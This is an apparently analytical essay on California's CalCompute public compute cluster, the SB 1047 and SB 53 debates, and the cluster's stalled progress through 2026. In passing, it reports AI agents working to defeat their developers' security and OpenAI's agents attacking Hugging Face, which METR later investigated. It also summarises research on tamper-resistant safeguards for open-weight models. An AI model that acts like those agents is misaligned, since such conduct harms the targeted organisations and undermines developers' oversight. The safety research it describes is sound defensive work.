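Public compute could also make AI safer by letting people outside AI companies study how models go wrong. Stella Biderman, executive director of EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds and studies open models, made this case to Marketplace. Biderman argued that companies may avoid publishing research that would expose them to regulation or lawsuits, as tobacco companies did with research on lung cancer. Outsiders can't easily check because the leading commercial models are all closed to some extent.

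EleutherAI wanted to know how to stop a model from giving instructions for biological weapons. It couldn't inspect the internals of a commercial model, so it trained its own from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), its resulting paper with the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that filtering dangerous material out of the training data gives open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering. Someone can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, but doing so reveals much less if the model never learned the dangerous material.

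This work directly addresses the open-weight problem, and it depended on computers provided by others. CoreWeave donated the GPUs for developing the filters, and researchers used Britain's public Isambard cluster for experiments in which they tried to break the safeguards. Public compute has therefore already supported research on one of the dangers it might increase.

A company could have done the same research, and companies do fund a lot of safety work, but that work competes for chips with everything else they do. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models this trade-off with a company that is assumed to use 50 percent of its compute to improve capabilities, 45 percent to serve customers and 5 percent for safety. At that assumed share, OpenAI's safety compute at the end of 2025 would have been about 85,000 H100-equivalents, or 85 times as much as a 1,000-chip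 public cluster. CalCompute could not have added much to the total amount of safety research, but it would have contributed research that companies do not want to do or publish.

A public cluster also wouldn't give independent researchers access to the inside of closed commercial models. They could study open-weight models, or smaller ones they train themselves. To test directly whether the results hold for the largest models, they would need either the companies' cooperation or a cluster big enough to train something comparable, which is the kind of cluster that worries Barnett.

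The two sides agreed little about where safety comes from, as EleutherAI's view of the bill shows. In August 2024 Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) applauded CalCompute in a letter to Wiener, but objected that the duties on developers would harm open-source AI. They argued that researchers and regulators can test open models more easily. That is correct, but everyone else can also modify them more easily, and they gave that much less attention in the letter.

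A California Assembly committee took up the research argument in 2025, when its analysis of SB 53 described the cluster as a way to "support AI research and safety testing".

### Concentration as a danger in itself

Some people think the greater threat is that too few people will control AI, so a public cluster would improve safety even if nobody used it for safety research. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that AI will concentrate power and weaken democracy unless institutions steer it elsewhere. It treats public compute as necessary but insufficient, because someone must still allocate it well. Garrido-Merchán adds that the organisations with the most compute also set the agenda for what people build and test. A company could therefore control both a technology and most of the research into its dangers.

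In a March letter on the bill, the digital rights group EFF (2024) made a milder version of the point. It did not oppose a public cluster as a counterweight to private companies, and thought a well-designed one could let California set high standards for reducing harm and protecting privacy.

The evidence that the owners of compute already abuse this power is thin. Sastry and colleagues saw no sign in early 2024 that cloud providers were using their position for political or ideological ends, though they acknowledged this could change. Concentration also makes oversight easier, because a government has fewer places to inspect that could train a dangerous model.

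But a government also has to be willing to inspect them, and very powerful companies can make it less willing. Barnett, who wants the hardware kept where governments can find it, lists the influence of AI companies among the ways that governments might lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett rates that influence as reversible and the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse. If that is right, a cautious government should accept some concentration now and regulate the companies firmly. Someone who doubts that a legislature can regulate a trillion-dollar company would draw the opposite conclusion, and calculations about chips can't settle that political disagreement.

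CalCompute's supporters can't argue both that it would weaken the large companies' hold on advanced AI and that it would be too small to add risk. A cluster of 1,000 chips is too small to produce a new frontier developer or to take any noticeable power from Google. A cluster large enough to loosen the companies' hold would have to let its users build advanced AI, which would bring the risk that Barnett describes. A small cluster can still change the agenda that Garrido-Merchán describes, because a few independent teams with a few hundred GPUs can find things that companies would rather not look for.

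SB 1047 also would not have regulated the danger that the concentration argument describes. The bill's critical harms included weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes by AI systems acting with little supervision, but a company that used AI to dominate an election or an industry would probably have broken none of its safety rules.

### Rules for using a public cluster

California could have reduced the conflict by controlling who used the cluster and for what. Sastry and colleagues expect the overwhelming majority of academics and nonprofits to use subsidised compute well, but they still want oversight because governments have sometimes funded needlessly risky science when they supervised grants badly. The final bill left such rules to the planning consortium. The coalition California Compute, which calls itself CalCompute in a 2026 funding appeal, was still asking whether people could abuse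 such a system and what safeguards should apply to their work.

Checking users is the easiest rule to apply. A university already knows who its researchers are, and a startup can show its registration and funding source. The burden falls mainly on people without an institution behind them, such as community groups and independent researchers, who were also meant to benefit. Identity is also a poor guide to intent, and a genuine student can still do something reckless.

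Reviewing projects catches more misuse. A public cluster nearly always has more applicants than chips, so its managers have to read proposals anyway, and adding questions about misuse would take little extra work for most proposals. A plan to map air pollution needs no further review, but a plan to train a model on the biology of dangerous viruses needs an expert and perhaps several weeks. Startups would have to reveal plans they would rather keep secret. Review also has a political drawback, because researchers who went to a public cluster to avoid asking a company's permission would now be asking the state's. Someone who wants to study how California's own agencies use AI might reasonably worry about that. Narrow, published grounds for refusal and a right of appeal would help.

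A limit on each project's compute would prevent large training runs. Even the half a million GPU-hours behind the Welsh and Cornish language models come to less than 10^24 FLOP on H100-class chips, so California could have capped every project at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the bill's threshold, without affecting work like that. The cap would have to be in FLOP rather than hours because a Rubin chip can do many times as much computation in an hour as an H100. It would exclude startups that wanted to train very large models, which would disappoint anyone who hoped CalCompute would produce a rival to OpenAI, but the cluster was never likely to produce one.

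The same cap would do nothing about small-scale misuse, and lowering it would not help because it would block ordinary work before it stopped the misuse. Puri compared harmful campaigns with ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures or training a product recommendation system, and found that the ordinary work needed more compute.

The remaining option is to monitor what people run. Some monitoring is fairly unobtrusive. Sastry and colleagues explain that a cluster serving a model to the public has constant internet traffic, while one training a model mostly reads data stored nearby, so an operator can often tell the two apart without opening any files. But to find out whether someone is removing a model's safeguards, the operator would have to look at the code and the data. Hospitals might then hesitate to bring patient records to the cluster, and privacy was one of the better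 reasons for having a public one. An automatic ban would also have blocked the tampering experiments in *Deep Ignorance*, where researchers attacked their own safeguards to see whether they held. Human reviewers could have approved that work in advance, which is another reason to prefer project review.

Restrictions on publishing would reduce openness the most. The state could require users to keep a risky model's weights on the cluster, where other researchers could test the model under supervision but nobody could download a copy. That seems justified for a model that might help with biological weapons. Applying the same rule to every model would end the open research that EleutherAI does, since outsiders could no longer download a model and check the findings themselves.

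Strict checks on small jobs would have added very little safety, because someone whom CalCompute turned away could have rented eight chips from a private cloud the same day, and SB 1047 would not have required the provider to ask what they were for. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from such controls. On that principle, CalCompute could have asked most users for little more than a name and a short description of their work, and its reviewers could have concentrated on the few projects that would have used a large share of its capacity or involved plainly dangerous material.

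## Did the two aims help or hurt each other in the fight over the bill?

CalCompute made SB 1047 a little more appealing, but there is no good evidence that it changed the outcome. Several critics praised the cluster but still refused to support the bill. Worry about concentrated power mattered more in 2024, partly because opponents also raised it, arguing that the safety rules would shelter the largest AI companies from competition.

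### Who supported the bill

SB 1047's first registered supporters came mainly from the AI field. For the April hearing, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) listed 38 supporters besides the three cosponsors. Nearly all were AI safety groups, small technology companies or investors, including Redwood Research, the Future of Life Institute, and student groups at Harvard and MIT. Committee staff wrote that "labor organizations" also backed the bill, but the list has only one, a council of ironworkers' unions.

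By June the list of supporters included new kinds of organization. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the 18 June hearing, names the state council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), the Latino Community Foundation and Chapman University. By the day of the veto the coalition was much broader. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the joint statement by cosponsors Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, claimed the support of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the state labor federation, the National Organization for Women, more than 180 artists and more than 120 employees of leading AI companies.

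The later supporters' reasons for joining are harder to establish. At the June hearing, SEIU's representative gave only a name and a position, which was all the committee allowed from anyone but the main witnesses. Wiener described the Hollywood figures, women's groups and youth activists as advocates of "commonsense, proactive technology safeguards" in the joint statement, which never mentions CalCompute. The unions may also have liked the idea of a public cluster, especially once the August amendments gave labor a place in planning it. Chapman may have wanted the computing time. Both guesses are reasonable, but the committee papers don't record either organisation's reasons.

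### What CalCompute brought to the coalition

ESCA Action is the only ally that CalCompute certainly brought to the bill. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, gives a wry account in which Economic Security Project Action had come up with the cluster, the safety groups had their own wish list, and "some kind of deal" put the two into a single bill. The blogger was plainly guessing about the deal, but the account fits what is known of the cosponsors, who had arrived with quite different concerns.

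The best evidence that the cluster won goodwill elsewhere comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). In its March letter, EFF took the position "support if amended" and asked that the bill concentrate on CalCompute. Without the cluster, EFF would have had little to support. It thought the bill had too many goals for one measure and that the safety rules were vague, and it disliked making cloud companies keep customer records that the state could demand.

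But EFF was asking Wiener to drop the part of the bill that two of the three cosponsors cared about most. He didn't, and EFF's representative repeated its conditional position in June. Chamber of Progress and Mozilla's group of signatories also praised CalCompute while objecting to the safety rules. In these cases, CalCompute lost support because it was in the same bill as the safety rules, and including it didn't win those rules any support.

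California Compute lists Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, among the bill's notable opponents, even though a public cluster was an obvious response to a problem she had raised. The Senate committee's staff introduced CalCompute with a newspaper article in which Li complained that the public sector was "significantly lagging in resources and talent". Her complaint was close to ESCA Action's own argument.

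CalCompute might also have helped by answering the charge that the bill was hostile to innovation. The sponsors sometimes used it this way. In its letter to the Assembly committee, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund promised "leveling the playing field for academics and startups", and Wiener made a similar argument for CalCompute when he opened the June hearing.

Once the questions began, Wiener stopped mentioning CalCompute. According to the CalMatters transcript, three Assembly members raised the bill's effect on innovation or its burden on companies. Each time, Wiener replied that the rules were light. He had refused to require a government licence, to make developers liable when they had acted reasonably, or to let private citizens sue under the bill. These were better answers than CalCompute, because cheaper chips from the state wouldn't make a company less afraid of a lawsuit.

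The alliance did give the cosponsors a common language, and each one's witness made the other organisation's usual argument to the committee. Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice said that a "handful of AI companies" were shaping the future without anyone's consent, and that a public cluster would "democratize" innovation. Ari Kagan of ESCA Action kept to catastrophic risks.

The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, went furthest in joining the two aims. She called CalCompute perhaps "one of the most amazing things this bill will do" and predicted that it would "create competition that will create safety amongst all players". It isn't obvious why competition would do that. Kagan had just said that voluntary promises make responsible companies fall behind in a race, which is a reason to expect the opposite. If Kagan was right, more competitors make the problem worse unless the same rules bind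 all of them. The two halves of the bill could then work together, but the safety would come from the rules rather than from competition.

### How much attention CalCompute got

Natalie Foster later described CalCompute as "hidden in the bill" and wrote in the CalMatters essay that much of the coverage had centred on safety. Foster had an interest in presenting the idea as overlooked, but the evidence mostly supports her. In July 2024, Fortune presented the bill as a conflict between people who wanted AI regulated for safety and people who thought regulation would stifle innovation. That framing leaves out anyone whose main complaint is that three companies own the computers. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) opened with the safety plans, the liability and the power to switch models off. Even Computer Says Maybe, which interviewed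 Olle about the cluster, called it a "lesser known part of the bill".

Legislators paid more attention to the economic case at first. The Senate committee's staff gave about three of their 38 pages to market dynamics and quoted ESCA Action at length. In June, the Assembly committee's staff summarised the CalCompute clause and noted that Wiener had agreed to move the cluster to the university system, but said almost nothing about its merits. They printed arguments from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and a group of startups and AI labs, but none from ESCA Action. At the hearing, no member asked about the cluster.

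Calling the cluster "hidden" is a little unfair, since ESCA Action's early releases had led with it. By September its own advocates were giving it less space, and they left it out of the joint statement on the veto. This was probably sensible, since reporters and lobbyists had good reason to care more about the safety rules. Those rules would have bound some of the richest companies in the world as soon as they took effect, while the CalCompute clause would have done nothing until the legislature funded a report.

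As a result, hardly anyone tested whether the two aims were consistent. Nobody at the June hearing asked whether CalCompute might add to the danger the safety rules addressed, and the question does not come up in the opposition letters the Assembly staff printed.

### The opponents' argument about monopoly

Opponents did have an economic argument, and it had at least three versions, which rest on different facts.

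The simplest argument concerns the cost of compliance. EFF warned that the bill's definitions were so unclear that very few people would understand how to comply, "paving the way for only those corporations with the most money". A large company can hire lawyers to interpret a vague rule and spread their fees over a huge business. EFF's version deserves more weight than most because EFF is not an industry group and wanted a public competitor to the large companies.

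Chamber of Progress based its opposition to the bill on the exemption for derivative models, which it thought would discourage startups from training models to rival the incumbents'. It was strange for a group that wanted an "abundance of frontier models" to oppose a bill that proposed public compute, though the group had praised that part.

A coalition of trade associations read the same version of the bill in almost the opposite way. It complained that the rules covered "any fine-tuning by downstream customers and users" (fine-tuning means training an existing model further). If that was right, startups that built on an incumbent's model couldn't avoid the rules either. The two complaints can't both be accurate, but together they support EFF's point about clarity. The Senate committee's staff also called the language on developers' duties "arguably overly vague".

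The objection that gave the sponsors the most trouble was that small companies adapt large models built by others, and can't build a business on a model that its developer might have to shut down. A San Diego entrepreneur whose company forecasts weather for farmers and landowners raised this worry when testifying against the bill in June, while admitting that the bill would not cover the company's current model. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) added that developers would be liable for misuse they could not control, and would therefore have less reason to build and release large models.

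This applies especially to open-weight models, because a developer can't supervise a model that strangers have downloaded. Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna, Democratic members of Congress from the San Francisco Bay Area, argued that the bill was too broad and could stifle open-source AI, according to California Compute. California Compute also lists as opponents Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, and Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Y Combinator, which funds very young companies, fought the bill as well. If developers stopped releasing open-weight models, startups would have to rent access to closed ones, which would give more power to the few companies that sell it. Someone who fully shared ESCA Action's views on market power could find this argument persuasive.

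Many founders disliked the bill, but startups were not united against it. No AI startup had registered opposition by June, and several small AI companies, such as Elicit, had registered support. The list of registered opponents grew from nine organisations in April to nineteen in June, plus two that would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it. Almost all were trade associations, including ones for advertisers, land title companies and fuel retailers.

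### The sponsors' reply

Wiener's main reply was that the rules did not apply to startups. He told the Senate committee in April that the "vast majority" of them would have "zero new duties", because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill did not yet set a minimum cost, so his figure reflected what such models cost in practice. By the June hearing the bill had a minimum. The Assembly committee's staff then wrote that only the legislature could change that minimum, and complained of "misconception" about the bill.

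There was also some evidence that compliance would be affordable. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told the Assembly committee that such testing took less than ten weeks for the models of the time and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million. METR took no position on the bill.

If testing cost $5 million, it would add 5 percent to a $100 million training run but only half a percent to a $1 billion run. EFF was right that a fixed cost is a bigger burden for the smaller developer. But even the smaller developer here can spend $100 million on a single model, so the rule might favour Google over a well-funded challenger without affecting a ten-person company at all. Testing was also only one of the bill's duties, and the cost of the legal risk is harder to estimate.

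The threshold does much less to answer the argument about dependence, because a startup with no duties of its own can still lose the free model it relies on. To answer that argument, the sponsors relied on amendments. The June version limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy", and Bauer-Kahan said the change came from listening to that community, which had asked how it could control a model that was out of its hands.

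That settled only the shutdown part of the complaint. Before releasing a model, the developer still had to consider what harm other people's changes to it might enable. An honest developer of a very powerful open-weight model might conclude that the model was not safe to release. Safety groups would have welcomed that decision, but a startup waiting for the model would have seen it as a loss.

In a letter to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), critics in Congress acknowledged the improvements in the August amendments but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

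CalCompute was the weakest of the replies and did little to settle the dispute, because its usefulness depended on which side was right. A public cluster the size of New York's could not have trained a replacement for a leading open-weight model in any reasonable time. Many of its users would have adapted models that companies had already released. If SB 1047 discouraged such releases, as opponents claimed, its safety rules would have made the cluster less useful. Startups had less to fear from the bill if the opponents were wrong.

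### Large companies against the bill

Most of the largest companies did not seem to think SB 1047 would protect them. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

Google and Meta's opposition is good evidence against the idea that large companies had shaped the bill to serve themselves, since companies don't usually fight a law they expect to profit from. Anthropic and xAI, two of their most serious challengers, were younger and smaller, yet more favourable to the rules.

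Opposition from large companies is weaker evidence against the idea that the bill would have entrenched them unintentionally. A company can dislike a rule that costs it $5 million even if the rule hurts a rival more. Meta had a special reason to object, because it released the weights of its leading models and faced the same uncertainty about downstream harm as smaller open-weight developers. Anthropic and xAI were not typical startups and could easily afford the duties.

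Wiener thought the companies' real concern was liability. In June he pointed out that they had just publicly committed in Seoul to evaluate their largest models for safety, so they could hardly say the evaluations were impossible. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General sue them if they broke that promise. On this view, the companies wanted to remain free to drop the commitment, a motive that has little to do with market share.

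Their opposition was useful to ESCA Action because it let Olle blame the veto on the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". This is a fair political point, but the companies' lobbying doesn't prove that they decided the result. Small-business groups, well-known academics and senior Democrats had asked for the same thing.

### Where the antimonopoly movement stood

Few other opponents of monopoly visibly joined ESCA Action in supporting the bill. Neither committee's list of supporters includes another organisation that works mainly against monopoly, and no antitrust official spoke at the June hearing. The closest to such a group in the joint statement is Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large online platforms. It sponsored a petition for the bill that more than 7,000 people signed.

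TechEquity, a group that works on the economic effects of technology, appears on neither the list of supporters nor the list of opponents. The Assembly committee's staff did quote the group's principle that "concentrated power and information asymmetries must be addressed", but they used it to introduce a discussion of existential risk.

Antimonopoly groups may have stayed away because the bill offered them little, especially after it lost the rule on cloud prices. They may also have found the bill hard to judge, since opponents were making a plausible antimonopoly argument against it. CalCompute did not turn the campaign for SB 1047 into a campaign against concentrated power. Only one organisation argued for the bill on those grounds, and its final statements were mostly about safety.

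### The veto

Newsom raised no objection to CalCompute. His message to the Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), never mentions it. The message describes the bill as putting duties on developers and on those who provide them with computing power, and creating a board to oversee them. Newsom also didn't discuss startups' access to chips or the power of the cloud companies, though he proudly noted that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

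Newsom's silence about CalCompute shows that he didn't need it as a reason for the veto, not that he liked it. This means CalCompute failed because of unrelated rules in the same bill. A separate bill might have done better, since CalCompute would cost nothing until the legislature funded it, giving the governor little reason to veto it. But it might also have died unnoticed in committee without the safety groups and film stars who made SB 1047 famous.

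Newsom's stated objections concerned how the bill decided which models to regulate. He wrote that a threshold based on cost and computing power could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as large ones. He also objected that the bill would impose strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model, and warned against curtailing innovation. Wiener replied that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that Newsom's office had not offered this input while there was still time to change the bill.

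CalChamber had fought the bill for other reasons. After the veto, CalChamber (2024) thanked Newsom and said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation". But Newsom's point about small models implies regulation that CalChamber would have strongly opposed. The $100 million minimum was the sponsors' best protection for startups. A law that regulated models by their danger, as Newsom seemed to want, would sometimes have to cover a company with twenty employees and one alarming model. The bill's safety and economic aims conflicted here, because nobody would have to test the cheap models that Wiener exempted to protect competition.

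## What has become of CalCompute since the veto?

CalCompute became law a year after the veto, but as of early December 2026 it still had no state money, no officially appointed planners and no chips. A volunteer group has taken over the planning. The state agency that was supposed to oversee that planning has recommended building the cluster so that independent researchers can test whether AI companies' models are safe.

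### SB 53, a lighter law with the same cluster

Wiener introduced a much smaller bill, SB 53, in 2025. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) combined the public cluster with protection for employees who report dangers. CalCompute made up about half of that version, a much larger share than it ever had in SB 1047. In June, a group of experts that Newsom had convened after the veto published its recommendations, as staff of the California Assembly privacy committee noted. By July, Wiener had added rules for AI developers to the bill.

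Encode Justice and ESCA Action sponsored the bill again, joined by a new third sponsor, the Secure AI Project, which works on safety policy. The California Assembly (2025) analysis lists these sponsors and includes TechEquity Action among the supporters. TechEquity was not listed as a supporter or opponent of SB 1047.

The developer rules in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) use the same training threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations, but most apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Every developer above the training threshold,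 whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from the large developers.

SB 53 omits SB 1047's requirements that developers hire outside auditors, withhold any model that poses an unreasonable risk and be able to shut a model down. It also does not require anyone who rents out chips to check their customers.

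The revenue test also addresses much of the complaint that safety rules protect incumbents. A startup with small revenue could spend $200 million training a model and have to do little more than publish a short notice, report incidents, be honest about risks and treat whistleblowers fairly. The Assembly's privacy committee, where opponents had testified against SB 1047 a year earlier, passed SB 53 10–0, according to California Assembly staff.

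The economic case got less space in the final law, SB 53, than in the campaign. SB 1047 opened with a statement that the state should help startups and academics get compute, but none of SB 53's sixteen opening findings mentions access to compute. The only finding that mentions competition lists it as a benefit of transparency.

### Section 11546.8

The CalCompute clause is now section 11546.8 of California's Government Code. It closely follows the August 2024 text of SB 1047, keeping the 14-member consortium inside GovOps, full public ownership and the preference for the University of California. The Secretary of GovOps appoints four members from universities and national laboratories and four technical experts. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three members from labour organisations, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates.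 Members are unpaid.

The consortium's report, due on 1 January 2027, must estimate what the cluster would cost to build and maintain, suggest funding sources, and propose who should govern it and how to choose its users. The report must also cover the state's technology workforce and the role of current public employees. The consortium dissolves once GovOps submits the report.

The last subdivision, (k), makes the section operative only when the legislature appropriates money for it, in a budget act or another measure. Until then, the section is part of the code but has no practical force, so the Secretary does not have to appoint a consortium and GovOps does not have to submit a report.

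The report is also due on a fixed date, regardless of when the money arrives. If the legislature first funded the consortium in the budget that begins on 1 July 2027, the report would already be six months overdue when work on it began.

SB 53's other provisions did not have to wait for a budget. The law also requires three other reports, due on the same day in January, on safety incidents, whistleblowers and whether to update the definitions of the companies it covers.

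### No money in 2026

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, three months into the fiscal year, so the 2026–27 budget was the first regular chance to fund the consortium. Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *California researchers are mapping public AI resources*, an article for the government technology outlet StateScoop, that the state left CalCompute out when the governor revised the budget in May. The final budget does not seem to have restored it, since the state never appointed a consortium and GovOps was still proposing a way to fund CalCompute in November.

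In January the governor had projected a small deficit, but by 14 May expected revenue over three years had risen by $16.8 billion, as the California Budget Center's *First Look* reports. Newsom mostly chose to save the extra money and continue existing programmes, and proposed no major new spending, according to the law firm Brownstein's *California Budget Report May Revise* (2026). The state also faced large federal cuts. In the final negotiations in June, legislators were arguing over in-home care for elderly and disabled people, the California Assembly's summary of the deal shows, and a plan for a computing cluster was not going to take priority over that.

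Cost alone can't explain the omission. Newsom's May proposal included $246.6 billion from the state's General Fund. A programme like New York's, averaging $50 million a year, would take about a five-thousandth of that, and in 2026 the state only needed to pay for a report by unpaid members. More likely, CalCompute lacked a powerful supporter in the negotiations. Under either of the main arguments for it, a year's delay would also do no visible harm, which made it easier to leave out of the budget.

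That June, Newsom announced a contract giving state agencies Anthropic's Claude, a private AI system, at half price, Fox-Sowell reports. Agencies can use Claude right away, while a public cluster would have taken years. But agencies that build their work around Claude will find it harder to move to a public system later, and ESCA Action had warned against that kind of dependence in April.

### A consortium that appointed itself

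A group of University of California students, alumni and faculty had been preparing for the appropriation. They run the California Compute website, and in spring 2026 they called themselves the UC CalCompute Coalition. The coalition's *What Is CalCompute?* lists the Economic Security Project, Secure AI, TechEquity and Encode as partners and notes that the site does not belong to the state. At that time, the coalition's *What the Consortium Does* explained that the consortium could not exist until the legislature funded it, and invited people to apply for nomination to its 14 seats.

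After the budget decision, the group formed its own consortium, now called the "2026 CalCompute Consortium". Its director, Daniel Romo, told Fox-Sowell that they did so because members already had the necessary connections. "GovOps gave us their blessing and we moved forward," he said. The consortium includes researchers from seven California universities, among them Stanford and the University of Southern California, and people from New York's Empire AI.

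The group is not the consortium described in section 11546.8, whatever GovOps told its organisers, because that section is not operative. Even if it were, GovOps could not have approved the full membership by itself, since the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee control six of the seats. The group's report will have the same legal status as any other submission from a campaign, and legislators may use or ignore it.

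The group also calls itself CalCompute in its appeal for donations on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects. The appeal says that the group is not a government agency, but also that its report is "due to the California legislature" and that it has "the mandate" to change the field. A donor could easily think that the state had commissioned the work. But the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the official register of agency reports, assigns the report to GovOps. In August 2026, the entry showed a due date but no filing.

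The law gave three seats to unions and three to public-interest advocates, so that people with no stake in having more chips would help decide how to use them. A self-appointed group can invite such people but doesn't have to. Its organisers also want the cluster built, and they are now estimating the cost of the cluster and the demand for it. Good researchers can do that honestly, but the legislature would be sensible to get a second estimate before spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

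The Manifund appeal is for about $13,700, equal to roughly two and a half hours of Empire AI's average budget. The request includes $3,700 for language models to help with research and writing, and $10,000 for renting compute. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, the compute money would buy 5,000 hours, or one GPU running for about seven months. That would cover a few small tests of open-weight models but not a serious trial of how a shared cluster performs.

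The appeal may not be the group's only source of money, and its members probably draw university salaries. They could survey existing machines largely by telephone. But the law also requires a costed plan covering construction, maintenance, governance and the workforce. A group that has to raise a few thousand dollars from the public is unlikely to have the engineers and accountants needed to price a data centre.

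The group planned to finish its survey and cost analysis in September, its rules on governance and use in October, and its work on jobs and partnerships in December. The final report had not appeared by 1 December 2026, and Fox-Sowell reported that the group expected it by 1 January. Romo described a statewide picture, which the group hopes to keep updating, of who has computing capacity, who needs it and how they might share it. That could be valuable even if the state never builds anything, because a college that needs a few GPUs for a month could find out who has idle ones.

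### GovOps gives the cluster a different job

The government had meanwhile turned its attention to safety. On 18 September 2026 Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which cites AI agents that worked to defeat their developers' security and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products. The order led to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which GovOps published in November after consulting the state's emergency office and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser.

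GovOps wants the state to set minimum safety standards for AI companies and to require independent checks during training, development and use. It also wants the state to be able to order an emergency shutdown, and to limit AI systems that design their own successors. Newsom's office led with these four proposals in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

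Independent verification organisations, which the state certifies to assess AI systems for risk, would do the checks. Newsom had signed the law creating them, SB 813, earlier in September. GovOps has until 1 January 2028 to certify them, according to The Next Web (2026).

The report includes CalCompute in this system. According to Fox-Sowell, it recommends that the state establish CalCompute as a publicly owned and operated resource where independent researchers could test advanced AI systems, evaluate safety measures and look for security risks. AI developers would pay for it through a surcharge on their fees to verification organisations.

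Two years after Newsom vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement, outside audits and a public cluster, his administration recommended versions of all three. GovOps proposes the cluster mainly as a way to check the companies' models, whereas ESCA Action had proposed it mainly as an alternative to the companies' computers.

Romo supports the recommendations but thinks they cover too little. Romo told Fox-Sowell that safety oversight is "a very important aspect" but too small a part of what the group is discussing to meet the wider need for "some kind of sense of control" over the private companies. Romo's argument is similar to Olle's in 2024. It is also vague, since a survey of computing capacity gives nobody control over OpenAI. A published test showing that one of OpenAI's safeguards fails might give the public more control.

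### Who would get the chips?

The recommendation leaves room for other users, but CalCompute's supporters each have a somewhat different idea of whom it is for. They include the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, whose campaign promised to fund it.

| Plan | Intended users | Source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Section 11546.8 | For the consortium to recommend, but the cluster must widen access to compute | An appropriation; the University of California may also take donations if it is the host |
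| UC CalCompute Coalition, spring 2026 | Public agencies, universities and other public institutions | An appropriation; agencies would pay flat prices, and academics nothing |
| GovOps, as Fox-Sowell reports it | Independent researchers testing AI systems | A surcharge on verification fees |
| Xavier Becerra's campaign | Startups, researchers and public institutions | A promise to fund it "fully", with no source named |

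Startups are the most likely to be left out. The UC CalCompute Coalition's *Public Cloud for Public Good*, an early sales page for the cluster, describes commercial clouds as the ones for private enterprise and offers startups nothing, although the coalition's later appeal for donations includes them. GovOps's recommendation has no obvious place for startups unless they work on safety.

According to the same page, the cluster will allocate compute to agencies instead of metering it, and researchers will face no usage caps that interrupt long experiments. On a small cluster, those promises would soon conflict, even before safety testers arrived. Colleges outside the University of California would also want time. The California State University alone has 23 campuses and nearly half a million students, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2026).

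A recent investigation gives some idea of how much computing safety work might need. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the evaluator METR spent six days examining the actions of about 1,200 agents, and used an OpenAI model to read more than 70,000 messages. The Next Web reports that the reading used roughly $400,000 of credits, which OpenAI gave METR for free.

At $2 an hour, $400,000 would buy 200,000 GPU-hours. An investigation of that size would use only about 2 percent of what a cluster of 1,000 GPUs could supply in a year, leaving plenty for other users. But finishing it in six days would take nearly 1,400 GPUs, more than the whole cluster. The investigation probably needed less computing than this, because OpenAI's prices cover more than the cost of its chips, but it would still have used a large part of the cluster for most of a week.

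Safety testers might therefore use little of the cluster over a year and still need nearly all of it at short notice. The state could keep chips idle for emergencies, which would be hard to justify to users waiting for access, or it could let an urgent investigation pause other work. Most training runs can save their progress and resume, so a startup or a doctoral student would lose a week rather than their work. The second option is much cheaper, but users would need to know the rule in advance, and somebody outside the testing groups would need to decide what counts as urgent.

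Routine testing raises a different problem, because researchers could test a closed model directly on CalCompute only if the company copied the model onto it. The model's files are among the most valuable things the company owns, and a cluster that held them would attract thieves and foreign intelligence services. It would need strict limits on who could enter the building and which programs could run near the files. Those limits would be hard to enforce on a machine open to community college students, so the state would probably have to buy a separate, locked-down system for testing.

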